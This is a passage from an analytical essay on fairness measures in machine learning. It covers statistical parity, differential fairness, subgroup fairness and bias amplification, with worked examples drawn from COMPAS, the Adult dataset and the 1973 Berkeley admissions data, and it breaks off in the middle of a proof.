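To support the claim that unfair conditions lower merit, Foulds and colleagues cite Verschelden's work on students, which argues that racism and poverty reduce "cognitive bandwidth" because chronic stress, poor health care and the fear of confirming a stereotype use up attention that other students can give to their work. They also cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people, in which people of colour, especially black respondents, experienced the most serious discrimination. The survey supports the idea that harms grow where groups overlap, but it does not show how much discrimination lowered anyone's grades.

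Unfair conditions justify parity only if they account for the whole gap between the groups. If they explain only one point of a two-point gap, an employer who hires at parity will hire 933 of every 1,000 applicants from the lower-scoring group, including 242 who would have fallen short of the standard even under fair conditions.

The correction is harder than the example suggests. Both groups' scores are equally spread out. If potential has the same distribution in both groups, this can happen only if everyone in the lower group lost exactly two points, or if people with more potential happened to lose more. Real losses vary. Suppose one applicant with a potential of 12 lost three points and scores 9, while another with a potential of 10 lost half a point and scores 9.5. Lowering the pass mark to 9.5 admits only the second applicant, although only the first would have passed at the original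 mark if nobody had lost points. Rahman and colleagues use a similar constant shift to match individuals across groups, and it has the same weakness.

Critics of affirmative action make a political version of this complaint. In a 1965 speech, President Lyndon Johnson compared American society to a hundred-yard race in which one runner's legs are shackled. When the other runner has gone fifty yards, the shackled runner has gone ten, so removing the shackles still leaves him forty yards behind. Foulds and Pan report that critics asked about the runners who were only ten or twenty yards behind, such as the children of the white working class. They answer that their method protects many intersecting groups at once and improved results for almost all of them. But this helps only people whose disadvantage follows an attribute in the data.

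### Whether potential is equal

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as intelligence or diligence (the "construct space"), from the records that stand in for them, such as test scores (the "observed space"). They describe two assumptions a decision-maker might make. "What you see is what you get" means the records reflect the qualities accurately. "We're all equal" means all groups have essentially the same distribution of the qualities, so a gap between groups' records comes from biased measurement.

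Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in this sense, a rule that equalizes decisions between them is non-discriminatory, meaning roughly that it does not distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. The guarantee fails if the groups are not equal. Suppose they really differ by one point and a biased test stretches the difference to two. Equalizing decisions then cancels the real point as well as the one the test added, which disadvantages the better-qualified group.

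Friedler and colleagues also allow a looser reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ today but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the local school. They note that the mathematics is the same under both readings.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think the moral question is different and add a further stage. People are born with potential, life turns it into ability, and measurement turns ability into a record. They call the distortion in the record "measurement bias" and the influence of life on ability "life's bias". Suppose women have worse records of repaying loans than men. Lenders may have given men more leeway over late payments, which is measurement bias. Or more women than men may be raising children alone and so find it harder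 to repay, which is life's bias.

From this they conclude that parity should be used if and only if potential is equal across groups and the gap comes from measurement bias or from *unjust* life's bias. The word "unjust" is needed because some influences on ability don't wrong anyone. In their example, parents in one culture read bedtime stories to their children more often. Those children may do better on tests, and some philosophers see no injustice in that.

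The bedtime stories show a weakness in the claim that potential is equal. Hertweck and colleagues use "potential" to mean what people are born with, while Foulds and colleagues use it to mean what people would achieve without unfair conditions, and bedtime stories contribute to that achievement. Foulds and Pan point out that race and gender are social constructs and that there is little evidence of biological differences in ability between such groups. This is good support for equality at birth, but parity requires the stronger claim that the groups remain equal after every harmless influence has had its effect.

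Hertweck and colleagues consider the reply that when a whole group tends to choose differently, something beyond free choice has probably caused it. Individuals make different choices, but the group's members are not responsible for this wider pattern. A luck egalitarian, who regards every inequality that people are not responsible for as unjust, can accept this reply. Someone who sees no injustice in the advantage children get from bedtime stories will reject it. This disagreement is about justice, so more data on test scores would not resolve it.

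Equal potential in the population also doesn't guarantee equal potential among applicants. Suppose each of two groups has 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have high potential. In group 1, 500 of the high-potential people apply, along with 500 others. In group 2, where bad schools have discouraged most people from applying, 200 high-potential people apply, along with 100 others. People with high potential then make up half of group 1's applicants and two-thirds of group 2's, so equal admission rates would admit too small a share of group 2's applicants.

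### Potential or present ability

Friedler and colleagues describe three reasonable ways to run college admissions. A college can admit the students who have achieved most by the time they apply. It can look for the potential applicants had at birth, regardless of how their circumstances have affected it since. Or it can act as a social equalizer and admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. They draw on Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity, for the idea that these disagreements are about when to level the playing field, and after what point to hold individuals responsible for their own choices and effort.

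The argument for judging applicants by their potential is that people are not responsible for the circumstances they grow up in, so they should not be disadvantaged by them. Hertweck and colleagues, who build this argument on work by Reuben Binns, note that it applies both to stunted ability and to a distorted record, since an applicant controls neither.

The argument is strongest where the decision itself develops ability. A university place is partly a means of catching up, since it gives a student who arrives behind several years of teaching. The argument is weaker for a licence to operate on patients. If the two-point gap appeared in a surgical exam and came entirely from worse training, a candidate who scored 8.5 would still operate like someone who scored 8.5, and patients who had no part in the injustice would bear the risk. Unfair conditions have deprived this candidate of training,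 and the remedy is to provide it before the exam.

If the exam is at fault, the conclusion changes. A candidate whose skill is two points better than the score deserves the licence by any standard, and a lower pass mark makes the exam more accurate. Foulds and colleagues call the hiring result in their example clearly unsatisfactory "under the presumption that the two groups are roughly equally capable" of doing the job. This presumption concerns present ability, so an employer who cared only about output would also object to the result. Their graph includes the harder claim that disadvantage has lowered ability itself, but the example does not test whether employers should correct for that.

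Hertweck and colleagues describe a case in which potential is equal, injustice has caused the gap, and parity is still wrong. Every child has the same innate risk of a severe and painful congenital disorder. Discrimination has left mothers in the green group living near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop it. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Suppose a perfect test finds the disorder in 40 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. Treating exactly those 50 violates parity. If doctors instead treat 25 in each group, they leave 15 green children with the disorder and give 15 orange children migraines without any benefit. This makes 30 children worse off and none better off, so nobody has grounds to object to using the perfect test. As with the blood test for diabetes, the treatment should follow present need, whatever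 caused it.

Parity can also be right where nobody has suffered an injustice. In another case from Hertweck and colleagues, drones rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city, where each drone saves more lives, and the other lives mostly in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer to live near their own group. Sending nearly every drone to the city saves the most people, but it might make city residents ten times as likely to survive as suburban residents. Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness requires a move towards parity, because everyone needs rescue equally. They would balance this against the number of lives saved, and they admit that their argument is weaker here than in the medical case. Still, the example shows that parity can be justified without the five premises.

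Parity also falls short of what the premises imply, because it fixes only how many members of each group get places. Decisions that followed potential would also determine which members get them. *Approaching fairness* (2016), a blog post by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, gives the example of a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent black people, who are not. Parity holds as long as the chain shows the promotion to the same share of each group.

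### Whether this decision is the place to correct

The assumption that there is no legitimate way for group membership to affect a decision fits an employer who hires for a single job. It is doubtful when applicants choose between departments that differ in how many people they admit, as at Berkeley. In that case, Foulds and Pan recommend parity within each department.

Suppose that no such route exists and that the other premises hold too. The university still needs a reason to make the correction itself. Foulds and Pan offer one that works even when nobody is sure whether a gap is unfair. Let p be the probability that it is, h the harm of leaving an unfair gap in place, and k the harm of removing a fair one. Removing the gap does less harm on average when

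p × h > (1 − p) × k, which means p > k/(h + k)

Foulds and Pan argue that h is larger than k, because an advantaged group usually has more resources to absorb a loss. A 50% chance that the gap is unfair is then enough, and if h is twice k, a one-in-three chance is enough. American employment law similarly requires an employer to justify a disparity once a plaintiff shows that a policy affects groups unequally, but it doesn't require anyone to justify parity. Foulds and Pan attach conditions, including that the loss of accuracy is small and that no better remedy is available.

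This calculation assumes that a correction helps the people it is meant for. Liu, Dean and colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), showed that it may not, using loans as their main case. Say that repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is q, the score rises on average only if

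75q > 150(1 − q), which means q > 2/3

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank will lend only to people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. A rule that pushes the bank to lend to disadvantaged applicants with chances between 67 and 80 per cent improves their credit scores on average. Parity may push the bank to lend to people with lower chances than that. Among 100 borrowers with even chances, 50 gain 75 points and 50 lose 150, an average loss of 37.5, and these borrowers find it harder to get the next loan. Hertweck and colleagues mention similar risks for a student whose course is too demanding and for a prisoner who reoffends on parole and returns with a worse record.

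Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), object to the method of starting from an ideal world. They compare it to ideal theory in political philosophy, which describes a just society and judges the actual one by its distance from that ideal. People can know this distance without knowing how the gap arose, who is responsible for closing it or what will happen if they try. In the test-score example, the employer could reach parity by raising the higher group's pass mark to 12.5, so that 31 per cent of each group pass. The decision would then be independent of group, as it is in the intersectional ideal world, but nobody in the lower group would be better off.

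Foulds and Pan say that bad ways of reaching parity should not be used. They do not expect one measure to rule out every abuse, and they want analysts and the people affected to check what a model does. The question of responsibility is harder, and Johnson's race may be the best reply to it. Better schools would help children who are six today, but an eighteen-year-old applicant cannot go back and attend them. Admission comes late for correcting this disadvantage, but it may be one of the applicant's last chances. This reply works where the applicant benefits from admission, but it does not justify a loan that the borrower will probably fail to repay.

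### Kong's objection that parity does too little

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticizes parity from the opposite direction. Kong argues that researchers who compare rates across combinations of attributes mistake the labels for the problem. In Kong's view, Black women are oppressed because of racism and sexism, and the categories "black" and "woman" matter because of the role they play in those systems.

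Kong's example is face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems and found error rates of 21 to 35 per cent for black women and at most 0.3 per cent for white men. A developer could respond by adding photographs of black women to the training data. Kong asks why the photographs were missing. The workers who collected the images may have thought of white or male faces as typical human faces. The technology companies employed few black women as developers and had no jobs requiring expertise in racist and sexist stereotypes, so their teams were poorly placed to notice the gap. Equalizing error rates could leave these conditions unchanged.

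In *Unfairness in AI* (2022), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Kong also briefly describes a dilemma in deciding which groups to compare. If a measure must cover every combination of attributes, researchers have to keep dividing groups by class, sexuality, disability and so on until only individuals are left. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 groups. If researchers stop earlier, they choose arbitrarily whom to protect, and anyone they leave out is in the position of the black women at General Motors. Kong argues that parity is fairness only in a weak sense, and that fairness in a strong sense would also have to address oppression.

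Islam and colleagues broadly agree with Kong that parity may not go far enough. They defend it as an important starting point, say that they try to build the causal structure of oppression into their approach, and leave correction beyond parity to future work. Their causal graph does include oppression, but their parity measure uses only protected attributes and decisions, so it gives the same result whether a gap comes from racism or from parents reading to their children.

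Correction beyond parity would also need a new argument, because equal potential and decisions that follow potential justify only equal admission rates. One such argument could start from what happens after admission. Suppose the university admits 500 applicants from each group, and the stress and money troubles that lowered group 2's scores continue. If 90 per cent of group 1's students graduate and 70 per cent of group 2's do, group 1 will have 450 graduates and group 2 will have 350. The university could equalise the number of graduates by admitting 643 applicants from group 2, of whom 193 would probably drop out. It could instead spend the money on whatever is making group 2's students leave, and Kong's criticism is a reason to prefer that.

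## Differential fairness: a parity measure for intersecting groups

Differential fairness is one of the parity measures that Kong criticizes. Foulds and colleagues designed it to put the intersectional view into practice. It compares how often each outcome occurs in every combination of protected attributes and reduces the worst mismatch to a single number, ε. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every two combinations s and s′,

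e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = y | s) / P(D = y | s′) ≤ e^ε

At ε = 0, all intersecting groups have the same chance of any given outcome. At ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, one group may be up to three times as likely as another to get a loan, or to be refused one.

The formula comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics under which one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Differential fairness keeps two of its guarantees. One group's average benefit from the decisions can't exceed another's by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever non-negative value one puts on each outcome, and someone who sees only the decision learns little about the person's race or gender. Both guarantees assume that the system's output is the final decision. An anonymous reviewer of the 2023 paper objected that ε measures the model and not what people do with it. Islam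 and colleagues agree and suggest measuring the model and its human user together.

The measure also extends the four-fifths rule, which US regulators wrote for employment cases. Under that rule, a disadvantaged group's hiring rate is evidence of discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Since −ln 0.8 = 0.223, the rule amounts to a limit of 0.223 on ε for the favourable outcome alone. Differential fairness covers every outcome, which matters when one of them is rare. If a bank approves 99 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of another, refusals are twice as common in the second group, and ε is 0.69. Approval rates of 50 and 40 per cent give an ε of only 0.22.

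Foulds and colleagues justify the measure with five criteria drawn from intersectionality. A definition of fairness should consider several attributes at once, protect every combination of them (such as black women), still protect each attribute alone (such as women), and protect minorities. It should also correct systematic differences between groups, "assumed to be due to structural oppression", instead of building them into the system. Only this last criterion involves a causal claim. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that more than one measure could meet these criteria, and they chose one based on ratios partly for its links to law and privacy.

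### A worked example and a proof

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with an invented university, whose figures they adapted from a medical study of kidney stones.

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

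Gender A has a higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has a higher rate overall because most of its applicants belong to race 1, which the university admits more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The largest ratio is between rejection rates. The university rejects 31.3 per cent of gender B applicants of race 2 (25 of 80) and 6.9 per cent of gender A applicants of race 1 (6 of 87), so ε = ln(0.3125/0.0690) = 1.511. For gender alone, the rejection rates are 22.0 and 17.4 per cent and ε is 0.233. For race alone, they are 28.0 and 11.8 per cent and ε is 0.867.

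The university passes the four-fifths rule for gender and race separately but fails it for combinations of the two. Gender A's admission rate is 94 per cent of gender B's, and race 2's is 82 per cent of race 1's, but the lowest rate among the four combinations is only 74 per cent of the highest.

The values of ε for gender and for race are both lower than the joint value, and Foulds and colleagues prove that this always holds. The rate for a whole gender is a weighted average of the rates for its races:

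P(D = y | gender) = Σ P(D = y | gender, race) × P(race | gender), summed over races

Each gender's rate is a weighted average of the rates for the combinations that include that gender, so it can't be higher than the highest of those rates or lower than the lowest. For any outcome, the largest log ratio between groups is the log of the highest rate minus the log of the lowest, so merging groups can't increase it. The same is true for any subset of the attributes, even when a Simpson's reversal occurs.

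This result reduces the number of groups to check. Five attributes with two values each make 32 full combinations, but 242 groups if one also counts broader ones such as "women" or "disabled women". Protecting the 32 combinations protects all 242 groups. Protecting only the broader groups may not protect the combinations, because rates can be equal for men and women, and for black and white applicants, but unequal among the four combinations of sex and race.

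### Subgroup fairness and the size of a group

Subgroup fairness, which Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018, also covers combinations of attributes, but it weights each group's disparity by its share of the population:

γ = |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | group)| × P(group), taking the worst group

Islam and colleagues compare the measures on a toy case in which 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority receive a favourable decision. If the minority makes up a share m of the population, γ is 0.7 × m × (1 − m).

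| Minority's share | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |

Members of the minority fare equally badly in all three rows, and ε stays at ln 8, but γ falls towards zero as the minority shrinks. Subgroup fairness also lacks the property in the proof. In data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, γ is higher for gender alone (0.066) than for gender and race together (0.060).

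Kearns and colleagues included the weight so that the reliability of an estimate of γ depends on the size of the whole sample, whereas estimating ε requires enough people in every group. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, show how quickly groups shrink as attributes are combined in the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The smaller gender group has 9,216 people, the smallest combination of gender and nationality has 963, and the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race has five. If none of those five earns a high income, the estimated ε is infinite.

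A simple fix is to add a small imaginary count to every outcome. For example, adding one to each of two outcomes turns zero out of five into one out of seven. The Bayesian paper also proposes a model that starts from the separate contributions of gender, race and nationality, and departs from their sum only as far as the data justify. For a group of five, the estimate rests mostly on the assumption that disadvantages add together, which intersectional theorists reject.

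### Bias amplification and the claim of upper and lower bounds

One can also calculate ε for the recorded outcomes that a system learns from. Bias amplification is the system's ε minus the data's ε, or ε₂ − ε₁. Foulds and colleagues offer it as the more politically conservative measure, in line with the infra-marginal view, because it counts only disparity beyond what already exists in society. When nobody knows how much of the recorded disparity is due to oppression, they informally describe ε₂ and ε₂ − ε₁ as "upper and lower bounds" on the system's unfairness.

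In the opening example, 50 per cent of group 1 and 32 per cent of group 2 would pass the first year, so ε₁ = ln(50/32) = 0.45. The university admits 50 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2, so ε₂ = ln(50/20) = 0.92. The system's unfairness is 0.92 if the whole gap in pass rates is unfair, 0.69 if half of it is, and 0.47 if none of it is.

But the infra-marginal view would not put the figure at 0.47, because on that view the university applied one standard to everyone and so treated nobody unfairly. The two differ because bias amplification treats the gap in outcomes as legitimate, while the infra-marginal view treats the gap in merit as legitimate, and that gap is wider here. A cut-off can turn a modest difference in people's chances into a large difference in decisions, even when it is the same for everyone.

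The upper bound can fail too. Suppose 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would repay a loan, and a bank lends to 40 per cent of group 1 and 60 per cent of group 2. Then ε is 0.41 for both repayment and lending, so amplification is zero. Yet if the repayment gap is legitimate, the bank has moved the log ratio from 0.41 in group 1's favour to 0.41 in group 2's favour, a shift of 0.81, which is twice the supposed maximum. The subtraction doesn't reflect the change in direction because ε measures only the size of the worst ratio.

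Past unfairness may also have hidden a legitimate difference. If bad schools have discouraged all but the most able members of one group from applying, biased records may make its applicants look only as able as the other group's. A university that then admits both groups at the same rate scores zero on both measures. The bounds are safe only if the fair gap lies between zero and the recorded gap and the records describe the right quantity.

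### Experiments on COMPAS and Adult

Islam and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks with a penalty for exceeding a target ε. They set the penalty's strength by choosing the fairest model that lost no more than 5 per cent of accuracy on a separate portion of the data. The models predicted reoffending for about 7,200 people in the COMPAS data, with race and gender protected, and incomes above $50,000 in the Adult data, with race, gender and nationality protected. The table shows results for models trained with a target ε of zero, tested on people who were not in the training data. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the positive cases and raises fewer false alarms.

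| Data and training | Accuracy | F1 score | ε | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 67.1% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| COMPAS, penalty on ε | 67.2% | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.33 |
| COMPAS, penalty on γ | 66.0% | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| Adult, no penalty | 83.1% | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.21 |
| Adult, penalty on ε | 79.5% | 0.38 | 0.31 | −1.08 |
| Adult, penalty on γ | 79.8% | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.65 |

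Islam and colleagues call the performance losses modest. That fits the accuracy figures, but the F1 score on the Adult dataset fell by more than a third. The negative amplification values are also hard to interpret as lower bounds on unfairness, because on the infra-marginal view, narrowing a legitimate gap is itself unfair to the people with more merit.

The values of ε in the table come from the models' predicted probabilities, not from their yes-or-no decisions. In earlier experiments, Foulds and colleagues reported both. On the Adult dataset, the penalty cut ε from 1.65 to 0.43 when they used probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.60 when they used decisions. At 1.60, one group can still be about five times as likely as another to get some outcome. A model can bring people's probabilities closer together while leaving most of them on the same side of the cut-off, and only the decision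 affects someone applying for a loan.

### Intersectional effects as causal interactions

Islam and colleagues call differential fairness "lightweight" because it requires neither a causal model nor estimates of each person's risk. But ε can't be used to test the causal graph that justifies it. The university's ε is 0.92 whatever caused the gap in scores. Foulds and colleagues offer a variant that holds a legitimate variable such as department choice fixed, but the analyst must already know which variables are legitimate.

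Another approach treats intersectionality as a claim about causes. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, respond to social scientists who find it hard to draw testable predictions from the theory. They argue that causal graphs can represent some of its characteristic claims, as claims about the effects of belonging to intersecting categories, and that researchers can then test them. The arrows alone are not enough for this. Arrows from race and from gender to hiring show that both matter, but not whether one changes the effect of the other. For that, one needs the rates in all four combinations:

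interaction = P(black women) − P(black men) − P(white women) + P(white men)

If the interaction is zero, being a woman makes the same difference for black and white applicants. Here are three employers, each with the same number of applicants in each of the four groups.

| Hiring rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.41 |
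| Employer 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points | 0.41 |
| Employer 3 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −40 points | 0.41 |

Differential fairness gives all three the same score, but they need different remedies. Employer 1 can raise women's rates by 10 points and black applicants' rates by 10 points, and everyone ends at 60 per cent. If Employer 2 does the same, white men and black women end at 60 per cent, and white women and black men at 70. Men and women then have equal rates, and so do black and white applicants, but the four combinations of race and sex still differ.

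Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures can distinguish such patterns. They simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people in each of five scenarios: no bias, bias on one attribute, separate biases that add up, bias only through the interaction of attributes, and both kinds together. The measures they applied to these decisions, including subgroup fairness and a close relative of ε, all stayed near zero when there was no bias and rose steadily as either kind of bias grew stronger. A high value therefore did not show which kind was present.

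They also report that the measures gave higher values for additive than for intersectional bias. This result is weaker, because it depends on how strong they made each bias. Their formal definition of intersectional discrimination also has a problem, because it requires an interaction but no overall difference between men and women or between black and white people. With four groups of equal size, only the pattern of Employer 3 satisfies it, and there white men do as badly as black women. The General Motors layoffs would not qualify, since the company's earlier refusal to hire black women had not excluded white men. Their own simulated intersectional bias would not qualify either, because it affects only black women and so lowers the average for women overall. A better definition would require that gender make no difference among white people and that race make none among men, which is the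 pattern of Employer 2.

Evidence of interaction is also hard to get, because the formula needs results for four combinations of attributes. Kanubala and Valera take a hiring study by Doris Weichselbaumer as a sign that ethnicity and religion act inseparably. In the study, women with Turkish names received fewer interview invitations than women with German-sounding names, and those who also wore a headscarf received fewer still. These results leave out women with German-sounding names who wore headscarves, so they don't rule out that the two penalties simply add up.

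The answer can also depend on the scale. In the admissions table, gender B's admission rate is 6.4 points below gender A's in race 1 and 4.3 points below it in race 2, so the interaction is only about 2 points. In ratios, gender B's rejection rate is 1.9 times gender A's in race 1 but only 1.2 times in race 2. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) usefully extends its tests to logarithmic scales, but it tests for interactions between the causal pathways behind a gap, not between two protected attributes.

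Kanubala and Valera conclude that researchers should break disparities down by cause. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, had already used a causal model to correct rankings for several attributes at once. In their example, a moving company ranks applicants by a qualification score that depends partly on a weight-lifting test. Gender and race can each affect the score directly, which is discrimination, or through the test, a mediator. The company may accept the test as a legitimate reason for a gap between men and women but not for a gap between races. In effect, it takes the infra-marginal view of gender and the intersectional view of race. The variant of differential fairness that holds a variable fixed can't express this distinction, because it does so for every attribute at once.

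Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Suppose the unbiased score is the weight lifted in kilograms. Women lift 10 kilograms less on average, and black applicants lift 5 less because they have had less chance to train. Managers also take off 2 points for women, 4 for black applicants and another 3 for black women. A black woman who lifts 60 kilograms then scores 51. The correction adds back the 9 points the managers took off and the 5 she lost on the test because of her race, which brings her to 65. It does not remove the 10-point effect of gender on lifting, so she still scores 10 points below an otherwise identical white man, who scores 75.

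*Fairness in Ranking*, a 2021 survey, notes that the user must supply both the causal model and the list of legitimate mediators. A manager who thought the test overstated how much strength the job requires would no longer accept the test score as a reason for the gender gap, and the same woman would score 75.

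## Department choice and the Berkeley admissions case

The moving company had to decide whether strength was an acceptable reason for ranking men above women. A similar question arises about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, a well-known case in fairness research. The university admitted about 44 per cent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of its 4,321 female applicants. If it had admitted the same total number of people at an equal rate for men and women, it would have admitted about 275 more women and 275 fewer men.

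The statistician Peter Bickel, with Hammel and O'Connell, investigated the gap between men's and women's admission rates in a 1975 article in *Science*. Berkeley's departments chose their own students, so the team compared the rates department by department, and the gap almost disappeared. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into, and that Bickel's team found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

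Statistics teachers usually show the six largest departments. The figures below match those in the University of Toronto course handout *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox*, with an added column for both sexes combined.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 601 of 933 (64.4%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 370 of 585 (63.2%) |
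| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 322 of 918 (35.1%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 269 of 792 (34.0%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 147 of 584 (25.2%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 46 of 714 (6.4%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | 1,755 of 4,526 (38.8%) |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a rate 3 or 4 points lower in C and E, yet their overall rate was 14 points lower. This happened because men and women tended to apply to different departments. More than half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to A or B, which admitted 64 per cent of their applicants. The other four departments admitted 26 per cent. This is the usual textbook case of Simpson's paradox, though a strict reversal would require women to have the higher rate in every department.

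In their 1975 article, Bickel's team traced the admissions gap to screening at earlier stages of education, where women were "shunted by their socialisation and education toward fields of graduate study" that were more crowded and less well funded, with fewer completed degrees and worse job prospects. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that retellings often stop at the department table and leave out this argument.

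### Mediator or confounder

Sex affects department choice, and department choice affects admission. Sex also affects admission directly if a committee treats a man and a woman with the same application differently:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

Department is therefore a mediator, although Foulds et al. and Islam et al. call it a confounder. A confounder would have to affect both the applicant's sex and the decision, and an applicant's choice of department cannot affect their sex.

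The invented university that Foulds and colleagues use to illustrate differential fairness shows the contrast well, because its figures come from a study with a real confounder. The study compared two treatments for kidney stones. The university's two genders correspond to the two treatments, and its two races correspond to small and large stones. Of the 350 patients who had treatment A, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who had treatment B. Doctors considered stone size when choosing a treatment, and large stones are harder to cure, so size affected both treatment and recovery.

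Treatment A cured 78.0 per cent of its patients and treatment B cured 82.6 per cent, so B looks better. To remove the influence of size, one applies each treatment's success rates to the same mix of stones, here the 51 per cent small and 49 per cent large among all 700 patients:

Treatment A: 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0 = 83.3 per cent

Treatment B: 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8 = 77.9 per cent

Treatment A is better, and the raw figures were misleading. A patient choosing between the two treatments needs the adjusted figures, whatever their views about justice.

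Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) do the same arithmetic for Berkeley in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* They apply men's and women's admission rates to the same mix of departments and get 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. The 4-point gap comes entirely from department A, and without it the adjusted rate is about 33 per cent for both sexes.

The calculation is the same, but the raw figures at Berkeley were not misleading in the same way. If sex and admission have no common cause, the 14-point gap is the total effect of sex on admission. Holding department fixed removes the part of that effect that runs through department choice, so the adjusted figures show only how men and women would fare if they applied to the same departments in the same proportions. Someone who reports only the adjusted figures has judged that women have no complaint about the part of the gap that comes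 from where they applied.

An analyst who wants to measure an effect should adjust for confounders, but should not routinely adjust for every mediator, because this can make any rule look fair. In the example of the 500 and 200 high scorers, the test score is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes the entire gap by construction. Islam and colleagues describe the variables they have in mind as "legitimate", so they see that a judgement is involved, but calling such a variable a confounder makes the judgement look like a statistical precaution. Economists have the same argument about whether to adjust for occupation when they compare men's and women's pay.

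### Parity within each department

Foulds and colleagues propose a variant of their measure, differential fairness with confounders, for cases in which a variable such as department choice is a legitimate source of disparity. A system satisfies it at level ε if, for every department c, every outcome y and every two groups s and s′,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = y | s, c) / P(D = y | s′, c) ≤ e^ε

This applies the original definition within each department separately and takes the value from the department with the largest disparity. At ε = 0 it is conditional parity, with department treated as the legitimate variable.

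At Berkeley, the six departments have these values:

| Department | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The value for the university is therefore 0.77, twice the ordinary ε for the six departments together (ln(44.5/30.4) = 0.38). It comes from department A, which rejected 38 per cent of its male applicants and 18 per cent of its female applicants. Someone who saw only the two values could think that women fared even worse within departments than overall, but department A, which had the largest gap, favoured women. That gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

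### The theorem about overall disparity

Foulds and colleagues also appear to prove that parity within departments protects people across the university. According to their theorem, which Islam and colleagues repeat, a system that satisfies the variant at level ε satisfies ordinary differential fairness at the same level, "even in the case of a Simpson's reversal". They conclude that the limits on unequal benefits and on what an outsider can learn about a person's sex or race also apply to overall admissions.

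The real Berkeley figures agree with the theorem, since 0.38 is less than 0.77. But they agree only because department A was so much harder on men. Suppose that every department had instead admitted men and women at the same rate, the one in the last column of the table. Then ε is 0 in each department, and the theorem implies that men and women have equal rates overall. Men's overall rate would be

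(825 × 0.644 + 560 × 0.632 + 325 × 0.351 + 417 × 0.340 + 191 × 0.252 + 373 × 0.064) / 2,691 = 1,213 / 2,691 = 45.1 per cent

and women's would be

(108 × 0.644 + 25 × 0.632 + 593 × 0.351 + 375 × 0.340 + 393 × 0.252 + 341 × 0.064) / 1,835 = 542 / 1,835 = 29.5 per cent

The overall ε is ln(45.1/29.5) = 0.42, so the theorem is false. The gap is slightly wider than the real one because equal rates remove women's advantage in department A.

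The mistake is in the second line of the proof. The first line correctly writes each group's overall rate as a weighted average of its rates in the departments:

P(D = y | s) / P(D = y | s′) = Σ P(D = y | s, c) P(c | s) / Σ P(D = y | s′, c) P(c | s′), each summed over departments c

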